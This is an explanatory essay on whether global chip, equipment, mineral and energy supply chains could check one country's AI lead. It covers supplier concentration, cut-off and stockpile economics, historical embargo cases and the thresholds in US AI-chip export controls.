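# Chip and energy supply chains as a check on one country's AI lead

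## What an AI lead is made of and who supplies it

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, and no country makes those chips alone. American companies design most of them. A Taiwanese company manufactures them on Dutch machines that contain German optics, South Korean companies supply most of the memory, and China refines many of the metals that go into the chips and the equipment around them. The hardware runs in data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city.

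Governments already use these links against each other. Since October 2022 the United States has applied export controls (laws that forbid sending a good or technology abroad without a government licence) to the advanced chips and chipmaking tools that China buys. China has responded by requiring licences to export metals such as gallium. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this practice weaponized interdependence, which means using control of a central point in an economic network to watch or cut off other states. The same links might restrain a country that tried to use AI to gain a position no other country could challenge. Only the United States and China could plausibly reach that position. Akimitsu (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, that Chinese organisations released 79 of a sample of 164 frontier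 models from 2025 and American ones released 68. Such counts do not show whose models are strongest, but no other country comes close to either total.

### Why computing power matters

Training a model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its output fits the training data. The computing power, or compute, that developers use for this has doubled roughly every six months in the era of deep learning, and capability has risen with it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is the length of task they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It has grown exponentially since 2019. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and assumes that investment in compute also improves the algorithms. Under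 that assumption, a chip shortage slows progress both by limiting training compute and by slowing improvements in algorithms.

The assumption is reasonable, because researchers test new algorithms by training models with them. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress, and it counts compute for experiments among the inputs to algorithmic progress. But the assumption rules out what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. If that can happen, a country that already has enough chips could lose every foreign supplier and still pull ahead.

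Compute also limits what a finished model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model completed the task until it was allowed at least 30 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Each token takes computing time, so a country with more chips can run more copies of the same model, and run them for longer.

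### What would make a lead decisive

A decisive lead is an AI advantage large enough that other states could no longer resist or catch up with the country that holds it. Higher scores on AI tests or more chips are not enough, because better software steadily lowers the compute needed to reach a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. It may fall faster for those catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks only at the models that reached an existing level of ability with the least compute, and finds that the requirement fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

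At a sixfold yearly gain, a rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute and no new chips would match the leader's present ability in about 15 months. At 16-fold it would take 10 months, and at 60-fold under seven. The leader will have moved on by then, so the rival stays behind, but by a matter of months. A gap of that size becomes decisive only if the leader can use it to do something the others cannot undo, such as disabling their weapons, or if its AI speeds up its own research so much that the gap keeps widening.

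Installed compute, the total AI computing power already running in data centres, should be considered separately from chips still to be delivered. A supplier can withhold future shipments, but its only leverage over machines the leader already owns is through spare parts and service.

### From design to data centre

The relevant chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's H200, which are built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. An accelerator combines a logic chip, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory beside it that supplies data quickly. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, follows one Nvidia accelerator through the supply chain and describes it as the result of capacity reservations across several companies and jurisdictions.

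Akimitsu's market shares are for 2025. Shares in manufacturing and memory change every quarter, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) give figures for the second quarter of 2026. For lithography, the authoritative source is the *2025 Annual Report* of ASML, the sole supplier.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Market share | Minerals and gases that enter | Source of share |
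|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (US) | 86% | None | Akimitsu |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (US arm of a German group) | 74% for the three | None | Akimitsu |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan) | 90% for the top five companies | Silicon metal, 87% of it from China | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Tin for the light source; rare earths in the equipment | ASML |
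| Deposition, etching, inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 70% of all chipmaking equipment for the top five companies, ASML included | Tungsten, copper, fluorine compounds, helium | Akimitsu |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of all foundry revenue; about 90% of the most advanced production | As for the two steps above, plus neon for older lithography machines | TrendForce; Epoch AI |
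| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% | As for the foundry | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | Copper, special glass cloth | Akimitsu |
| Servers and networking | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (US) | Many suppliers, no dominant one | Gallium, arsenic and germanium in optical and power parts | None |
| Electricity | Local generators and grids | Local | Gas, coal, uranium | None |

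An AI accelerator starts with its design. Nvidia's engineers specify the chip and its software, then use electronic design automation programs to lay out billions of transistors, simulate the circuit and check it against the manufacturer's rules. AMD sells competing accelerators, and Google and Amazon design their own, as do Huawei and Alibaba in China. The design programs are hard to replace, even with three sellers to choose from, because engineers must verify that the tools, the libraries of ready-made circuits and the factory's process work together.

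Manufacture starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, on which a factory builds the chips in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a film of material, coat it with light-sensitive photoresist, and print the pattern onto the resist with light. They then bake and develop the resist, etch away the exposed material, sometimes implant ions to tune the silicon's electrical behaviour, and strip off the remaining resist. Finishing the chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. Japanese companies are important suppliers of the photoresist, and much of the etching and cleaning uses hydrogen fluoride.

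Printing limits how small a chip's features can be. Engineers estimate the smallest printable feature, CD, with the Rayleigh criterion, CD = k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how much light the optics gather, and k₁ is a factor for everything else in the process. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33. If k₁ is 0.3 for both, the older machine prints features of about 43 nanometres and the EUV machine about 12. A factory without EUV can expose the same layer several times with shifted patterns, but this adds steps and defects. An EUV machine costs €170 million to €200 million, and the newest type about €350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

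A foundry is a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC's lead over other foundries is widest in the newest processes, such as "3 nm" (the name of a generation, not a measured width). TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes a temporary single-supplier situation at 3 nm, partly because designers settle most chips one to three years ahead and cannot easily move a finished design to another factory. TSMC already has competitors at 2 nm. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. But those were processors for PCs and phones, and neither company comes close to TSMC's volume. Samsung's share of foundry revenue was 5.9% in the second quarter, barely above the 5.4% of SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry.

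Memory makers stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK hynix's share of the HBM market fell from 64% in mid-2025 to 50% a year later as Samsung caught up, so even a market with three sellers can shift quickly. China's CXMT has no share in Counterpoint Research's HBM figures, but its share of the ordinary memory market has risen from 4% to 10% in a year.

Packaging joins the logic chip to the memory stacks. TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a thin silicon layer full of wiring, which gives denser connections than conventional packaging. TSMC's 90% share depends on how narrowly one defines the product. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, forecast that 28% of 2026 capacity would be "CoWoS-like", which would leave TSMC with about 72% if those lines all belong to competitors. Amkor and SPIL have taken on orders that TSMC could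 not fill, and Intel offers a rival process in the United States.

Contract manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards and build them into servers and racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) places this work in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico, and calls it much harder to trace than the earlier steps. No government could easily block this assembly work, although a shortage of network switches or cooling equipment can leave delivered accelerators idle. The last input is electricity. The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts by January 2026, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Most of that power comes from plants in the same country as the data centre, so a foreign government can interfere with it only through fuel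 and equipment.

### Which steps are chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step where suppliers are so few that one government can block it and buyers cannot soon replace it. Akimitsu measures how concentrated suppliers are with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, so a lone seller scores 10,000. US antitrust agencies regard a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier AI models scores about 1,150, cloud computing 1,410, packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. Concentration rises towards the physical inputs, many of which are in "supplier countries", meaning states other than the United States and China that hold a chokepoint. These are chiefly the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Germany.

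The index does not measure how badly a buyer needs the product. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, for a score of 9,804, but the logic chip in an accelerator is made of silicon. Gallium compounds go into radar, telecommunications chips, LEDs and power electronics, so an embargo would affect a data centre mainly through its power converters and optical links. *Mineral Demands for Resilient Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, rates gallium's potential for disruption above that of any other semiconductor material, but the concern is largely about defence chips. It gives fluorine, which almost every chip needs, only a "moderate" rating. China also processes about 90% of rare earths, seventeen metals used in strong magnets, optics and chipmaking equipment, but a cut-off would hurt machine makers before it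 hurt chipmakers.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Phones, PCs and networking chips used most of the remaining logic production. If Taiwan lost part of its logic capacity, AI companies could outbid phone makers for what was left. Packaging and HBM have few other buyers to outbid, so losing supply there would reduce accelerator output almost one for one.

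The main bottleneck in chip production also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025 and memory after that, with the memory shortage likely to last through 2027. TrendForce, however, still described packaging as severely short in April 2026. Both expect the supply of advanced logic to tighten as accelerators move to 3 nm. Someone designing a control in 2026 cannot assume the same input will be scarcest two years later.

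### Dependence in layers

Each supplier depends on others. TSMC cannot expand its most advanced production without ASML's machines, and the memory makers now need them too; some customers have reportedly offered to pay for the EUV machines in SK hynix's new production lines. ASML buys from 5,100 suppliers, but only one, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, supplies its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. ASML told investors that if Zeiss ended the relationship or could not produce for a prolonged period, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business."

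The laser that produces the light comes from another German company, TRUMPF. In an EUV machine, a generator shoots 50,000 tiny droplets of tin a second through a vacuum chamber, and the laser turns each one into a plasma that glows at 13.5 nanometres. TRUMPF (2025) describes its partnership with ASML as "close and exclusive"; its newest laser has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons. The beam starts in a small, precise laser from Access Laser, a company near Seattle, and TRUMPF's amplifiers raise it to as much as 40 kilowatts, according to *EUV laser amplifier system* on the trade site Optics.org. The Taiwanese foundry's Dutch machine therefore depends on an American part. ASML also counts Chinese controls on minerals among the risks to its supply.

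The earlier in the supply chain a cutoff occurs, the longer it takes to affect accelerator output. Epoch AI estimates that logic chips leave the foundry process about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before, so a halt at either step would reduce deliveries within months. A halt at Zeiss would stop production of new lithography machines, but the hundreds already in factories would keep running, so accelerator output would continue for some time and then stop growing. The earliest suppliers have the fewest substitutes, but cutting off their supplies is too slow to help much in a crisis of a few weeks and is better suited to countering a build-up over several years.

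### Denial, deterrence and delay

A dependence could check an AI lead in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

Denial means the inputs do not arrive, and the country cannot build or run the computing power it needs. Akimitsu shows why losing supply matters more than price for many inputs. A rise in an input's price raises the product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a mineral makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise adds less than 1% to the chip's cost, and the buyer pays. But if the mineral is not for sale, there may be no chip. Price matters more for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI puts memory at 63% of what the big US designers spend on accelerator components, so doubling its price would raise those costs by well over half.

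Denial would be proven if accelerator output fell, or installed compute stopped growing, and did not recover after stocks ran out and buyers had tried the alternatives. The disruption would also have to last long enough for a rival to catch up. Suppose suppliers froze a leader's compute while a rival kept doubling its own every six months. A rival that started with half the leader's compute would draw level in six months, and one that started with a tenth would need about 20 months. An embargo that collapsed before then would have narrowed the lead but not ended it.

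In a case of delay or added cost, the inputs arrive late, at a higher price or in worse quality, and the buyer adapts. The signs are prices or delivery times that jump and then recover, and new suppliers. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 removed as much as 40% to 50% of the world's neon, which chipmakers need for the lasers in older lithography machines, and prices surged. According to CSIS, the large chipmakers drew on reserves and adjusted their machines to use less neon, and a year later the price was almost back to its pre-war level. Japan's 2019 restrictions on hydrogen fluoride for South Korea ended similarly, though accounts of the damage differ. CSIS sees no significant effect on the Korean chip industry, while Bean and Kuehn write in *Building Resilient Supply Chains* that the controls disrupted companies' operations and forced them to develop suppliers at home.

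Neon and hydrogen fluoride both had other sources, but only ASML sells EUV machines, so these cases are weak evidence about what would follow its loss. They do fit Marciniak's more general point that chokepoint power is greatest at first and then fades as the target stockpiles, finds substitutes and builds its own industry. China's reliance on foreign AI chips has followed that course, falling from 90% in 2021 to under 60% in 2025, according to Morgan Stanley data that the newsletter *Weekly* (2026) quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*.

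Deterrence works without an interruption if the leader holds back, or bargains, because it fears losing its inputs. This is the hardest of the three to establish, since a government may hold back for many other reasons and rarely admits to yielding. Good evidence would be a specific threat from a supplier, followed closely by a change in the leader's course, with documents or officials' testimony connecting the two. The threat must also be believable, and suppliers have a lot to lose by carrying it out. For example, customers in Taiwan accounted for 25.5% of ASML's sales in 2025, those in South Korea for 25.0% and those in China for 29.1%. A leader that expects a cut-off can also weaken the threat by stockpiling first, and its fear of losing future chips lessens as its installed compute approaches what it thinks it needs.

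## How to tell whether losing a supplier would stop production

A country can buy most of an input from one foreign supplier and still manage without that supplier, or depend completely on an input that makes up a tiny part of its costs. Five questions help distinguish these cases, and they are best asked in order because an early answer may settle the matter.

1. How concentrated is supply? Only sellers of the grade the buyer can use should count, since a chip factory cannot run on ordinary industrial chemicals.
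2. Can a government legally command the supplier?
3. How easily can buyers replace the input, with another seller's version or by changing their process?
4. How long would stocks last?
5. How long would a new source take to build?

Production stops if a government can block most of the supply, buyers cannot replace it, and stocks run out before a new source is ready. If any of these conditions is not met, production will probably be delayed or cost more.

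### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the founding theory of how trade gives one country power over another in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), prompted by Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War. Both sides gain from trade, but if one would lose far more from an interruption, the other can ask for political concessions in return for continuing to trade. A large state can create this dependence deliberately by steering its trade towards smaller partners. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) contrasts this with Adam Smith's expectation that free trade would run "in a great number of small channels", none of them worth worrying about. Hirschman did not think free trade would remove the imbalances of power. He devised an early form of the Herfindahl-Hirschman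 Index to measure how concentrated a country's trade was.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) makes a distinction that explains the order of the five questions. Sensitivity is the harm a country suffers before it has had time to change its policies, while vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has tried the alternatives. Market shares and first-week price jumps are evidence of sensitivity, but lasting leverage comes from vulnerability, which depends on replacement, stocks and new sources. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) makes the similar point that dependence and risk do not always coincide in supply networks, and it simulates cut-offs instead of relying on measures of exposure.

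Hirschman's theory concerned pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs, such as the SWIFT system for messages between banks. A state with authority over a hub can shut out an adversary (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from the traffic (the "panopticon effect"). In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner argues that a hub gives more leverage than an ordinary trade tie because changing trading partners is easier than leaving a whole network.

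Critics object that this model fits finance better than physical goods. A payment system becomes more useful as more banks join, so a small rival is worth little, whereas a second chemical plant is useful even with one customer. Buyers can also stockpile chemicals, but not bank transfers. Drezner notes that states have seldom succeeded with the method in energy and transport, and Farrell himself agreed, in Japan SPOTLIGHT's *What Is Weaponized Interdependence?*, that information and financial networks are the main factor. The objection is strong for most chemicals and metals but weaker for EUV machines, because ASML has no smaller competitor that could expand.

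An assessor also has to ask who can command a supplier's own suppliers, as well as who governs the country where it operates. *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Beaumier and Cartwright, 2024) divides the chip industry into four networks, covering design, materials, production equipment and assembled chips. The United States accounted for only 13% of trade in assembled chips in 2019. When it barred the Chinese company Huawei from buying American chips and tools that year, Huawei kept buying from foundries in Taiwan and South Korea. In August 2020 Washington tightened its foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The foundries now risked losing American design software and machines if they supplied Huawei, so they stopped. Huawei's chairman put the cost at about $30 billion a year.

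### What a cut-off does to costs

Economists measure how easily one input can stand in for others with the elasticity of substitution, here written s. A low value means hardly at all. Clayton and colleagues derive the damage from a complete cut-off when s is above 1. If the blocked inputs make up a share w of the producer's costs, then

log rise in cost = −ln(1 − w) / (s − 1)

The formula comes from the lowest cost of making one unit of the product, P = (Σ aᵢ pᵢ^(1−s))^(1/(1−s)), where pᵢ is the price of each input and aᵢ reflects its importance in production. Each term's share of the sum equals that input's share of costs. Removing the blocked inputs, whose combined share is w, therefore leaves 1 − w of the sum. The new cost is P × (1 − w)^(1/(1−s)), and taking logarithms gives the formula.

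Suppose the blocked input makes up 1% of costs, so the top of the fraction is about 0.01. If s = 1.1, the bottom is 0.1 and costs rise by about 10%. If s = 5, the bottom is 4 and costs rise by about 0.25%, one-fortieth as much. The increase grows without limit as s falls toward 1. At s = 1.01, costs rise to 2.7 times their old level.

When s is 1 or less, the complete loss of an input stops production, however little that input costs. The inputs are complements, so more of one cannot make up for the absence of another. For example, a factory without photoresist cannot resume production by buying more silicon.

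A partial shortage does less damage. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, calculate the effect of losing 20% of an input that makes up 1% of an economy's costs. If replacement is impossible (s = 0), output falls by 20%. If s is 0.05, which is still very low, output falls by only 2.7%, because users give up the least valuable uses first. But the damage rises quickly as the shortage grows. By the same calculation, losing half the input at s = 0.05 would cut output by about 36%.

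The formula for a complete cut-off also shows why a coalition of suppliers needs nearly all its members. Suppose a buyer gets one input from several countries, and s, which measures how well one country's version replaces another's, is 5. Blocking half of purchases (w = 0.5) raises the input's cost by about 19%. Blocking 85% raises it by 61%, and blocking 95% by 111%. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) concludes that even slight diversification can greatly reduce a dominant supplier's power. A small seller that refuses to join an embargo can weaken it out of proportion to its size.

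The hard part is choosing s. Its value rises with the time available to adjust, since a glassmaker cannot switch a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight but may manage it within months. It is also higher for a whole economy than for one factory, because an economy can import the finished product or shift work to other firms. The higher figure is appropriate for estimating effects on national income, but the factory's figure is usually more accurate for the output of AI accelerators.

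### Stocks and new sources

The time a buyer has to adapt follows from a simple formula:

days left = stock / (daily use − remaining supply)

Germany's gas storage holds about 246 terawatt-hours (TWh) when full. Before 2022, the country used about 1,000 TWh a year, or 2.7 TWh a day, so full storage would last 90 days with no other supply. Russia provided 55% of the gas, so losing only Russian supplies would leave a gap of about 1.5 TWh a day, which storage could fill for about 160 days. If users also cut consumption by 20%, storage would last about 255 days. It would stop shrinking if consumption fell to the level of the remaining supply.

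The calculation has to run month by month because averages can mislead. German gas demand, for example, is about three times as high in winter as in summer. For chips, an assessor should add to the stock any unfinished chips that have already passed the affected step, because those will still ship. The size of the stock is often a guess. *Weak Links in Finance and Supply Chains are Easily Weaponized*, a WITA article by Farrell and Newman, points out that companies guard their supply-chain information and governments lack an overview.

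The result needs comparing with how long it takes to bring in new supply. Spare capacity elsewhere usually matters more than new construction. Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG) on 17 December 2022, almost ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and its new terminals supplied only about 3% of normal consumption that winter. Existing terminals in Belgium, the Netherlands and France contributed more.

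### Japanese chemicals for South Korea, 2019

In July 2019 Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations, apparently in response to Korean court rulings on forced labour during the Second World War. Japanese companies then needed a separate licence for each sale of sensitive goods to South Korea, and each licence could take up to 90 days. Japan made about 70% of the hydrogen fluoride used in chipmaking, and about 90% of both the photoresists and the fluorinated polyimide. The controls seemed to threaten a third of South Korea's exports.

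That forecast was based on market share. Beaumier and Cartwright attribute the outcome to the limits of Japan's legal control over suppliers and to South Korea's ability to replace what it lost. Japan bought almost all its raw hydrogen fluoride from China and purified it, so South Korea bought more from China directly and expanded its own purification capacity with help from Japanese firms. It also found photoresists in Belgium. Some Japanese companies moved production to South Korea or third countries, where the licensing rules didn't apply. Chipmakers used their reserves in the meantime. By 2021, South Korea's chip exports were only 1.2% below their 2018 level.

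Exports dipped in 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic and the US measures against Huawei came in the same period, which may be why accounts of the damage differ. Japan required licences rather than imposing a full embargo, so the case is better evidence of what happens when supplies are delayed than when they are cut off.

*A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) uses the dispute to explain how such a control can backfire. A dominant seller normally keeps weaker rivals out by offering its customers a better deal. A ban removes that offer, which gives the customer a reason to help pay for a rival's improvements. Once the customer and the rival have invested, the customer has little reason to return when the ban ends unless the old supplier cuts its price. In the model, this happens only if rivals are already good enough to be worth the investment, as makers of purified hydrogen fluoride were.

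### Ukrainian neon, 2022

In the neon shortage, fighting interrupted supply without any government having to order it. A laser designed for neon cannot simply run on another gas, so a test that stopped at the third question would have predicted a shutdown.

The stock formula gives a different answer. If half the normal supply still arrives, reserves last twice as long as in a complete cut-off. If factories also cut their use by a quarter, reserves last four times as long. CSIS found that the large chipmakers got through on reserves and savings of this kind. The price surge therefore showed that they were sensitive to the disruption, in Keohane and Nye's terms, but they were not very vulnerable to it. This evidence is mainly about large companies, and smaller ones with thinner stocks may have fared worse.

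### Russian gas for Germany, 2022

Germany is the best test of the method because economists published a forecast, with its assumptions, before the cut-off happened. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), published on 7 March, predicted that stopping Russian energy imports would cost Germany 0.5% to 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the short run. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6% to 12%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called such use of mathematical models irresponsible, and Germany kept importing Russian energy.

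Russia then made the decision itself, cutting flows through the main pipeline from June and stopping them at the end of August. German GDP fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. The forecast of total damage held up well, although two of its assumptions did not.

| | Assumed in March 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gas from other suppliers | 5% of normal consumption | About 33% |
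| Gas saved by switching power stations to coal or nuclear | Almost 20% | Very little |
| Remaining cut in consumption | 30% | About 20% |
| Economic result | GDP 0.5–3% lower than without a cut-off | One quarter of contraction, then stagnation |

Norway and LNG exporters supplied far more gas than the economists had expected, at very high prices. Power stations saved far less gas than expected, because faults at French nuclear plants and a drought left Europe short of electricity. Industry cut its gas use by 26% and households cut theirs by 17%. The chemical company BASF, for example, made less ammonia in Germany and imported it from its plants abroad.

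Germany's record rules out a catastrophic loss, but it doesn't settle how easily the economy can substitute for gas. Nobody can observe how the economy would have grown with Russian gas, but a loss of 12% of GDP would imply that it had been about to grow extremely fast. For their pessimistic case, Bachmann and colleagues assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.1 and a 30% gas shortage, which gave a loss of 2.2% of GDP. An elasticity of 0.05 would have given about 11%, close to the most pessimistic rival studies. For the 20% shortage that actually occurred, the two elasticities give losses of about 0.7% and 2.7%, and Germany's record is compatible with either.

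Gas stocks explain less of the outcome than many Germans believed when they argued that five more months of Russian imports, from April to August, had saved the country. Moll and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the original forecast, find that those imports came to about 100 TWh, while storage still held about 160 TWh at the end of the winter. With the same consumption and an April cut-off, storage would still have been about a quarter full when winter ended.

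### Common errors

Assessors often overstate dependence on a supplier because they rely on what its customers tell them. BASF's chief executive warned in March 2022 that losing Russian gas could bring Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War. By July the company was telling investors that its largest site could run on half its maximum gas demand. Managers know the limits of their own plants but are less aware of what other firms can do, and German managers also had a commercial interest in keeping cheap gas. Moll and colleagues conclude that Germany's leaders overestimated the country's dependence and were more cautious towards Russia than they needed to be. Assessors can also understate dependence if they rely on a government under embargo, which has reason to exaggerate how well its industry is replacing imports.

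The resilience of a whole economy does not show that a particular industry could withstand losing a supplier. German industry as a whole hardly shrank, yet output in gas-intensive sectors such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%. A country that seeks an AI lead needs accelerators in particular, and its production of them could collapse after the loss of a supplier even if its GDP held up.

Forecasts based on substitution also assume that higher prices will give buyers a reason to use less or switch. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, stresses that good policy was essential to the German result. The government paid households and firms a sum based on their past gas use, so they still saved the full market price of any gas they didn't use. A price cap would have weakened that incentive and made the shortage worse.

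Finally, an assessor who studies inputs one at a time will understate what a coalition can do, because the formula for a complete cut-off adds up the shares of all the blocked inputs before calculating the damage. With s = 1.1, losing one input worth 1% of costs raises total costs by about 10%, but losing five such inputs together raises them by about 67%.

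## Setting the limits on chip sales

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the country's rules on chip exports. Most of the buyers it wants to stop are in China, and most of the chips come from factories in Taiwan. A rule can cut off supply only if it covers the right chips, binds companies outside the United States and leaves the buyer without an adequate substitute. BIS has rewritten its rules many times since 2020, at first because companies found ways around them and later because the US government changed its mind about which chips it wanted companies to sell.

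### The parts of a chip control

An export control needs a measure that exporters can read off a chip's specification sheet. The main one is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that does 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 1,600. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts operations of different lengths on one scale. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

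The threshold is the score at which a sale needs a licence. A low threshold restricts gaming cards and costs American companies sales, while a high one allows useful accelerators to be sold without a licence. If the threshold is published, designers can also make chips that score just below it.

Since October 2023, the chip rules have depended on the buyer's headquarters as well as the destination, so sales to a Chinese company's branch in Singapore also need a licence. The rules also set how BIS reviews licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve, and under "case-by-case" review it weighs each application. BIS can allow or block sales by changing the review policy, without changing the threshold.

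### Reaching Huawei's chips in Taiwan

In 2019, the US government barred American companies from supplying Huawei. The ban also covered foreign goods if controlled American content made up enough of their value, generally more than 25%. Chips that Huawei designed and TSMC manufactured fell below that threshold because the American machines and software used to make them don't become part of the chip.

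BIS got round this in May 2020 by changing the test from what a chip contains to how it is made. Under a new version of the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip needed a US licence if Huawei had designed it and the factory used certain American equipment or software, as every advanced foundry does. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, so in August BIS dropped the condition about design. A chip made with the listed equipment or software now needed a licence if Huawei was a party to the sale or the chip would go into a Huawei product. TSMC made its last shipments to Huawei in mid-September.

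The rule works only if the foundry knows its customer. In 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside one of Huawei's accelerators, and TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese designer.

In October 2022 BIS applied the same method to a whole country's AI chips, with a broader aim. According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), the United States had previously withheld chips that were likely to have military uses or whose sale would end its advantage in certain commercial technologies. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies as a whole.

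### The October 2022 limits and the chips that fitted under them

The 2022 rule required a licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used accelerator, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s. BIS evidently set the thresholds to cover it. The rule included link speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips idle.

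The limits applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a chip that failed one was exempt. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed to 400 GB/s and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It also slowed the links on the much faster H100 and sold that version as the H800. Neither chip lost any of its rated AI computing performance. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that hid much of the delay from the slower links.

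In October 2023 BIS removed the condition about links, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. A designer could still have avoided the rule by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones that each scored less. To prevent this, BIS added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip that scored at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more, just below the A100's 6.0.

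The H100, for example, scores 15,832 on 814 square millimetres, for a density of 19.4. If a designer cut it into four, each piece would score 3,958, which is under the 4,800 limit, but the density would still be 19.4. To get under the lower limit as well, the designer would have to cut it into ten pieces, each scoring 1,583, and then connect all ten to match one H100.

The rule also created a lower band of chips that exporters could sell to China only after notifying BIS, which could then demand a licence. The band began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of 2.9, which put it outside the band. It used the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with much of the computing hardware switched off, which lowered both its score and its density.

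The table below gives scores calculated from Nvidia's published specifications. Nvidia often advertises twice the speed that the rules count, but the higher figure applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
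| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Over | Over |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | Under | Over |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Over | Over |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | Under | Under |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 | Over | Over |

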